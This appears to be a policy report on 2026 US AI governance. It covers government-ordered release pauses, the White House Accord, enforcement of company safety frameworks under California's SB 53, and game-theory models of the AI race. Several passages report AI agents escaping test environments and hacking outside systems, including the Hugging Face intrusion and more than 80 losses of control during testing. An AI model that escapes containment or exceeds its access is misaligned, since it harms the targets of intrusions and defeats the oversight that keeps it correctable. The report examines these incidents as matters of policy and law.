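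The order was an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on export-control law, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use.

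OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of vetted partners. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. The administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which cites Axios.

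### Why this looks like licensing

Analysts with different politics saw these events the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the June order was in practice an involuntary preapproval regime. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise", and the progressive Center for American Progress agreed.

They argue that a company's consent means little if it could lose its main product by refusing. The Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market within hours, without publishing any criteria. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that other developers would then have reason to accept a government "request", since resisting would probably hurt them more than complying. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure why it complied, but it delayed a planned launch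 and waited for the government's approval, as a company would under a licensing system.

This system still creates no duty to have a safety plan. Officials judge one model at a time, mainly on its hacking ability, and do not require the developer to publish thresholds or commit to safeguards against other risks. Anthropic's detailed plan did not prevent the Commerce Department from shutting off its models. The order's framework might conceivably include a request for similar documents, but the White House refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of October, outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. Because the framework is officially voluntary, a developer that declined to write a plan would not break any law.

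The federal government has thus informally reached the fifth step of the scale, permission, without imposing the first. Officials can stop a release they consider dangerous, but companies have little guidance on how to prepare for the next one, and the public has no document to hold a company to.

### The White House Accord

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or gained access to outside systems. Calls for regulation grew, and Trump responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

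1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and oversees the repairs.

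The Accord goes further than Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 by covering models during training as well as at release, and by including an outside check on the company's controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors or set a common test method. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a published plan or a condition for holding a model back.

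The Accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

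CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies set on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but they will not be a legal minimum. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date.

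Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of 4 October, by around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Which explanations fit the events

Since 2025, Congress has passed no law requiring a safety plan, and the dispute over preempting state laws best explains why. Members of both parties have proposed duties for frontier developers, but they disagree about what should happen to the state laws. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, combined duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws that target model development. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the bar. A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding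 duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Floor preemption removes much of what industry hopes to gain from a federal law. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states and warns that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. His argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for safety plans, because the three state laws on plans are very similar and none requires a plan from a small business. The dispute over preemption also can't explain Congress's earlier inaction, since Wiener was already complaining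 of paralysis in Congress nine months before the Senate vote on the moratorium.

Fear of losing to China is a weaker explanation. It helps explain why officials prefer light rules, but not why there is no rule at all. Trump used it to argue against state laws, and RANE made a similar argument against Trump's own limits on releases. But in June the administration took two of the most capable American models off the market while Chinese companies kept releasing theirs. Writing and publishing a plan would burden a developer far less than a shutdown of nearly three weeks. In Congress, concern about China has also encouraged legislation. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

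Industry lobbying seems to have weakened and delayed some rules, but it has not been able to block all of them. Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, which failed, and executives objected to a 90-day review, which was shortened to 30 days. But the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Sacks and Elon Musk appeared to have persuaded Trump to drop the June order, but he signed it the following week. The companies also differ in their positions. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* mentions that Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft safety bill.

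Doubt about what to require gave Newsom his main reasons for the 2024 veto. But it doesn't explain well why no federal law requires a plan, because a law can require one and leave most of its content to the developer, as California's does. The doubt is more serious for stronger laws. Cato points out that a law strong enough to stop a dangerous model could also let a president punish a company he dislikes. After the June shutdown, this is a practical worry for members of Congress who might otherwise support such a law.

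The White House's preferences are partly separate from all four explanations. Its letter to Utah, a state that Republicans control, opposed almost exactly this kind of legal duty to have a safety plan. The administration may have objected more to state laws than to safety plans, since it has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. But by December 2026 it had consistently chosen voluntary agreements over a legal duty to have a plan.

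### Congress after the midterms

Before the November elections, few people expected Congress to act. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought an AI bill would be "impossible" before the vote and probably also in the session after it. He was then promoting a narrow bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" under their own control.

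The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January 2027. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Trahan may advance her version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The old Congress sits until January, and its most likely action on AI is the limit on chip exports.

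The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats may easily agree on floor preemption, but it could make a law harder to pass because it gives up the single set of national rules that might attract Republican votes.

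## How to read what a published plan commits a developer to

Since Congress requires no plan and California leaves most of the content to the company, a developer's obligations depend heavily on its own wording. Plans mix firm promises with hopes, descriptions and permissions, sometimes in the same paragraph. To find the promises, a reader can look for five things:

1. The trigger, meaning the ability or event that brings the promise into effect.
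2. The test that detects the trigger, and how much room it leaves for judgement.
3. The promised action. "Will" and "will not" commit a company, while "may", "aim to" and "as appropriate" don't.
4. The person or group that decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the action is sufficient.
5. The exit, meaning anything that releases the company, including its power to rewrite the plan.

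In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is not a safety plan, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The action is as firm as it could be, but the trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs. No test would reveal that change, so nobody outside Anthropic could show that the company had broken the promise.

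### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the triggers are the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI checks whether a model has reached them, first with automated evaluations and then with more expensive expert testing. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the decision.

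At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for models that dangerous. This is one of the strongest promises in any plan, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing those specifications. Its earlier rule, described in an update for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025), allowed further development only of models with a "post-mitigation" score of "high" or below. That score took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could keep developing a very dangerous model if it judged the safeguards good enough.

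The framework also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a given area if another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that its own change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

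The last condition requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival, so the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival's filters stopped 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still meet this condition. The condition on overall risk might rule out such a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. OpenAI can also argue most easily that a change adds little risk when a rival has been very careless, because dangerous help is then already available elsewhere. Outsiders could at least see the public acknowledgement.

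### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. For each dangerous ability, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some of Anthropic's own plans are fairly definite. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures. But its only promises to delay a model are in an appendix, and they apply only to models it calls "highly capable".

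A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The definition is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, to roughly double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause. The July revision clarified that progress at a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

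Once Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, its promise depends on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own overall risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs, as far as it can tell |
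| A close race in which some competitor has weak safeguards, or in which the evidence is unclear | No delay, though it "would strongly consider" one |

The third row describes the race to release that people worry about, and in that situation Anthropic promises a procedure instead of a delay. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

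Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to catch up if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

### What became of the promise to pause

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Pausing was still the default in that version, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

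Version 3.0, in February 2026, reversed this. Anthropic now has to delay only in the first two situations in the table, and only for highly capable models. It dropped its general promise to pause but kept a narrower promise to delay.

Anthropic's reason for revising the policy was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

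According to Anthropic's version history, version 3.1 clarified in April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, which any company can do with or without a plan.

The rewrite also added promises that outsiders can check more easily. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and give an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees. An outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but calls these "not hard commitments". It kept an older promise to have a third party review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review happens about once a year and doesn't assess whether the results were safe.

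### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published plans in 2025. They revise these plans, so it is worth checking for a later version before relying on the wording below.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" as triggers, with early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. For misuse risks, staff must then write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and an internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. The commitment is much weaker if the available safeguards are inadequate, because the response then "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold".

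The framework also gives Google DeepMind wide room to depart from it. Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of these protocols may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones. That sentence includes none of the conditions OpenAI has to meet, which are to confirm what a rival did, announce its own change and stay more protective than the rival.

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta firmly commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold and not to release one that reaches the high threshold. However, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario that Meta cannot adequately mitigate. If a competitor has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model is arguably no longer unique, and the commitment to stop development might not apply. This exception is easy to miss because it is part of the threshold's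 definition.

xAI's Risk Management Framework has the most precise tests. One condition for deployment is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. Another is that it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they do not believe. Anyone with the test results could tell whether xAI had kept these promises. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, so a precise promise can still be a weak one.

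### How California enforces a company's own plan

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published plan or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The developer may change the plan at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic supported the law partly because it would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". A company can still abandon a safeguard openly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that California trusts companies to design their own practices because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. According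 to the report, the state still has to settle how detailed the plans should be.

Fining companies for breaking their plans gives them a reason to promise less, because a company with a vaguer plan is safer from a fine even if its model is more dangerous. If xAI deployed a model that answered 2 in 20 restricted queries, the attorney general could prove a breach with one test result. If a plan promised only to keep risk "acceptable", the attorney general would have to show that the company had not really judged the risk acceptable, or had misled people about that judgement.

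The first public dispute under SB 53 was about vague wording in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI had skipped them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

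OpenAI had clarified this point in the report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. So OpenAI interpreted the trigger, chose the test and decided the result. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

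The Midas Project's complaint remains an allegation. The group could bring a specific complaint only because the Preparedness Framework named specific safeguards, so a company might want looser wording next time.

### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both its designated plan under SB 53 and the public summary of its plan under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and that it includes practices that go beyond the law.

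The two OpenAI documents define danger similarly but attach different promises to it. The top tier for cyberattacks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Reaching Critical means a halt or safeguards during development, but reaching the legal document's top tier doesn't require any particular action. In that document, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it decides whether a model has reached a tier partly by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

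The legal document is also weaker on what happens before release. OpenAI may approve a model for further development if its risk is acceptable, but does not expressly promise to stop developing one whose risk is unacceptable. It assesses the risks of models it has deployed externally, but assesses internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. The document does not make the safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute a fixed requirement, so a similar complaint based on it alone would be much harder to make.

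The legal document is broader in other respects. It includes harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track, although OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for it. It has no clause that releases OpenAI from its commitments because of what rivals do, but OpenAI has little need for one because it decides for itself what is acceptable.

This is what one would expect if fines encourage vagueness, but it does not prove that OpenAI wrote the document to avoid fines. OpenAI may have had other reasons, since the EU's duties were about to become enforceable and both legal regimes cover topics that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices. An attorney general could therefore argue that a breach of the Preparedness Framework still violates SB 53, but no court has considered that argument.

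Anthropic separated its documents earlier. It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic's summary, the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. It sets out tiers of ability with corresponding safeguards, and also covers the security of model weights and incident response.

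Anthropic calls the scaling policy voluntary and defines "catastrophic risk" differently there, centring on threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. SB 53's definition includes much smaller disasters, so the legal document must cover them. The scaling policy contains the promises about delays, risk reports and outside reviewers. Readers can easily confuse the two documents, especially since Anthropic puts both under one heading on its page about voluntary commitments.

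In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real", and he worries that companies could do the same with any legally required risk report. His criticism is fair about enforcement. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which was in a document it regarded as voluntary.

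But Anthropic gave competition as its reason for that change and had already moved its legal duties elsewhere, so fear of fines does not explain the change well. The two pairs suggest that own-plan enforcement has led companies to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces, which is a milder effect than making them give up those promises.

### What the penalties are

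California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Once New York's law takes effect in January, the maximum fine there will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois won't require companies to have a plan until 2028, so a company can't violate the state's law by breaking its own plan before then.

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in turnover, 3% would be $150 million. These fines are for breaching the AI Act, so a company that breaks its own plan risks a fine mainly if it has also failed in one of the Act's duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks.

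### What has led to a finding

By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly found that a frontier developer broke SB 53. The most serious cases so far concern the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, and they rely mostly on older laws.

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Safety plans depend on these tests, because a developer can't otherwise find out whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. So a company can face legal trouble for how it tests a model as well as for failing to test it.

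California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its title page does not cite SB 53.

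The older laws may have suited the case better than SB 53, under which a developer that breaks its plan faces a fine. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines he seeks are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The unfair competition law also covers any misleading statement. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

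Some of the facts are undisputed. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion itself, and according to the complaint it told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California has not proven that OpenAI deceived anyone, that its conduct was unlawful, or that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had since strengthened.

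Four nonprofit groups have made a broader claim under the same unfair competition law, seeking a court order rather than fines. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of violating that law in connection with incidents in which models acted without human control.

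The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in general, so even a voluntary safety plan can have legal consequences if it makes a claim about safeguards that is false and likely to mislead customers. Here too, a specific claim is easier to disprove than a vague one. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents on their safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced any finding of deception in these investigations.

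The European cases are at an even earlier stage. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

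## How to test the argument that missing rules cause a race

Fines and lawsuits change the timing of a release only if a developer expects them to cost more than it gains by hurrying. People who want a common rule believe that this gain is too large for a careful developer to pass up while its rivals are free to take it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither acted selfishly. Whether the name fits depends on several claims that people seldom state separately.

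### The premises

1. A developer gains a great deal by arriving before its rivals.
2. Safety work takes time or computing power, so a developer that does less of it arrives earlier.
3. Doing less of it makes a severe accident more likely, and others bear part of the damage.
4. A developer that slows down alone cannot count on its rivals to follow.
5. Nothing that already exists, such as lawsuits, customers' distrust or current law, cancels the gain from hurrying.

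If all five premises are true, each developer hurries even though all of them would prefer a slower race, and a rule that bound everyone could leave every developer better off. Many people in the industry accept the fourth premise. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own.

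Developers race because of the prize for winning, and a missing rule only leaves them free to do so. Saying that missing rules "cause" a race therefore means that some particular rule would have made developers more careful. A rule could do that only by making haste less profitable or by assuring each developer that its rivals would be careful too.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100. If they keep the same pace, they split it. If only one shortens its safety testing, it launches first and takes 70, leaving 30 for the other. Each release with shortened testing also adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that destroys both developers' stakes.

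A developer that hurries alone therefore expects 70 × 0.95 = 66.5, and its careful rival 30 × 0.95 = 28.5. If both hurry, the chance of an accident is 10% and each expects 50 × 0.9 = 45.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 28.5, B 66.5 |
| A hurries | A 66.5, B 28.5 | A 45, B 45 |

A gains 16.5 by hurrying, whether B hurries or is careful. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and each ends up with 45 instead of 50.

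Each company would gain 5 from a rule that bound them both. A company can therefore race while sincerely asking for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of UChicago Harris, similarly says that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026).

The table includes only the companies' own gains and losses. Its numbers would be the same if an accident also did 1,000 of damage to other people, even though two hurried releases would then do those people 100 of damage on average, as much as the whole prize.

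To make care the better choice, a fine that was certain to be imposed would have to lower the payoff from hurrying by more than 16.5% of the prize, or $165 million for a prize of $1 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would reduce the payoff for a company that hurries alone from $665 million to $664 million. A single fine of that size would deter hurrying only if the prize were worth less than about $6 million. The EU's maximum for a company with $5 billion in turnover is $150 million, slightly short of the $165 million needed.

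Real fines are also uncertain. If a developer thought it had a one in ten chance of having to pay, the fine would have to exceed $1.65 billion to deter it, which is more than the prize. A company whose plan allowed quick testing could hurry without risking the California fine. The example also leaves out court orders, lost customers and damaged reputations, any of which might cost a company far more than the fine.

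### How much danger the second developer adds

Developers do better by being careful if hurrying is dangerous enough. If each hurried release adds a risk p, hurrying against a careful rival yields 70 × (1 − p), which is less than the 50 from being careful once p passes 2/7, or about 29%. Against a rival that hurries, hurrying yields 50 × (1 − 2p) and care yields 30 × (1 − p), so care is better above the same threshold. Above 29%, both developers would therefore be careful without any rule.

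This result depends on adding the two risks together. If the risks are instead independent, both companies survive two hurried releases with probability (1 − p)², and care becomes the better reply to a hurrying rival only when p passes 40%. Between 29% and 40%, each developer does best by copying the other. At 35%, for instance, a developer with a careful rival gets 50 from care and 45.5 from hurrying, but one with a hurrying rival gets 19.5 from care and 21.1 from hurrying.

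Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both players are careful and one in which both hurry, and both players prefer the careful one. Each will stay careful without the threat of a penalty, but only if it is confident that the other will too.

If only the first hurried release could cause the accident, the second would add no danger, and hurrying would remain the best reply to a hurrying rival no matter how high the risk. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar assumption about a race to build superintelligence, that whoever finishes first determines everyone's fate. A second racer would then change who wins but not how dangerous the winner's system is.

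In that model, a lone builder gains W, the value of winning, if its system is safe, and loses a much larger amount, D, if it is not. If neither side builds, neither gains or loses anything. Building alone stops being worthwhile once the probability of doom exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, and the essay concludes that an agreement not to build would then be feasible, though verification would be the hard part.

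*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a similar race. Both rivals would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so the prospect of it doesn't affect when each one acts, and the fear of coming second determines the timing instead. This no longer holds if each hurried project adds its own danger, because a developer that holds back then makes itself safer too. Each release of an ordinary frontier model probably does add some danger, since two companies' models can fail or be misused separately.

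Some remarks by executives fit a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by cheating even if it were sure its rivals would pause. But it would still have strong reason to support a joint pause in public, so the remarks do not show which game the companies are in.

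### More rivals and more information

Real races have more than two participants, and each knows something about how the others are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model that includes both complications. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

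If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ / (en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
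|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes every row worse, and so does giving teams more information when there are only two. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. TheSMALLER that lead, the fewer precautions the winner takes.

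Both patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster therefore falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. The model assumes one decisive winner and certain disaster if that winner takes no precautions, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases.

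*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same industry resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause catastrophe.

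When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is worse for the firms than the two-developer example, in which both companies still expected to make money.

The models differ on what happens when one company commits to being careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In the two-developer example, however, B would take its 66.5. The fourth premise, that rivals won't follow, therefore does not hold in every race and needs checking.

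### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop, and cannot start again. The leading firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both go at least as far as a monopolist would, but stop no later than a firm that kept wrongly assuming its rival was about to stop. So competition may push the technology further, but only up to that limit.

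If each firm is very slow to learn that the other has stopped, the limit can disappear. There is then an equilibrium (a set of choices from which neither firm gains by departing alone) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Distrust can have the same effect. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low enough. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. In that range, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

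Companies can usually slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this by letting each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level.

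| Effective hazard | Outcome when firms see each other's progress |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and restraint are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not |

The lower limit reflects what firms gain if both race, with each one's progress partly cancelling the other's, and the upper limit reflects what one firm gains by racing against a rival that will race regardless. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

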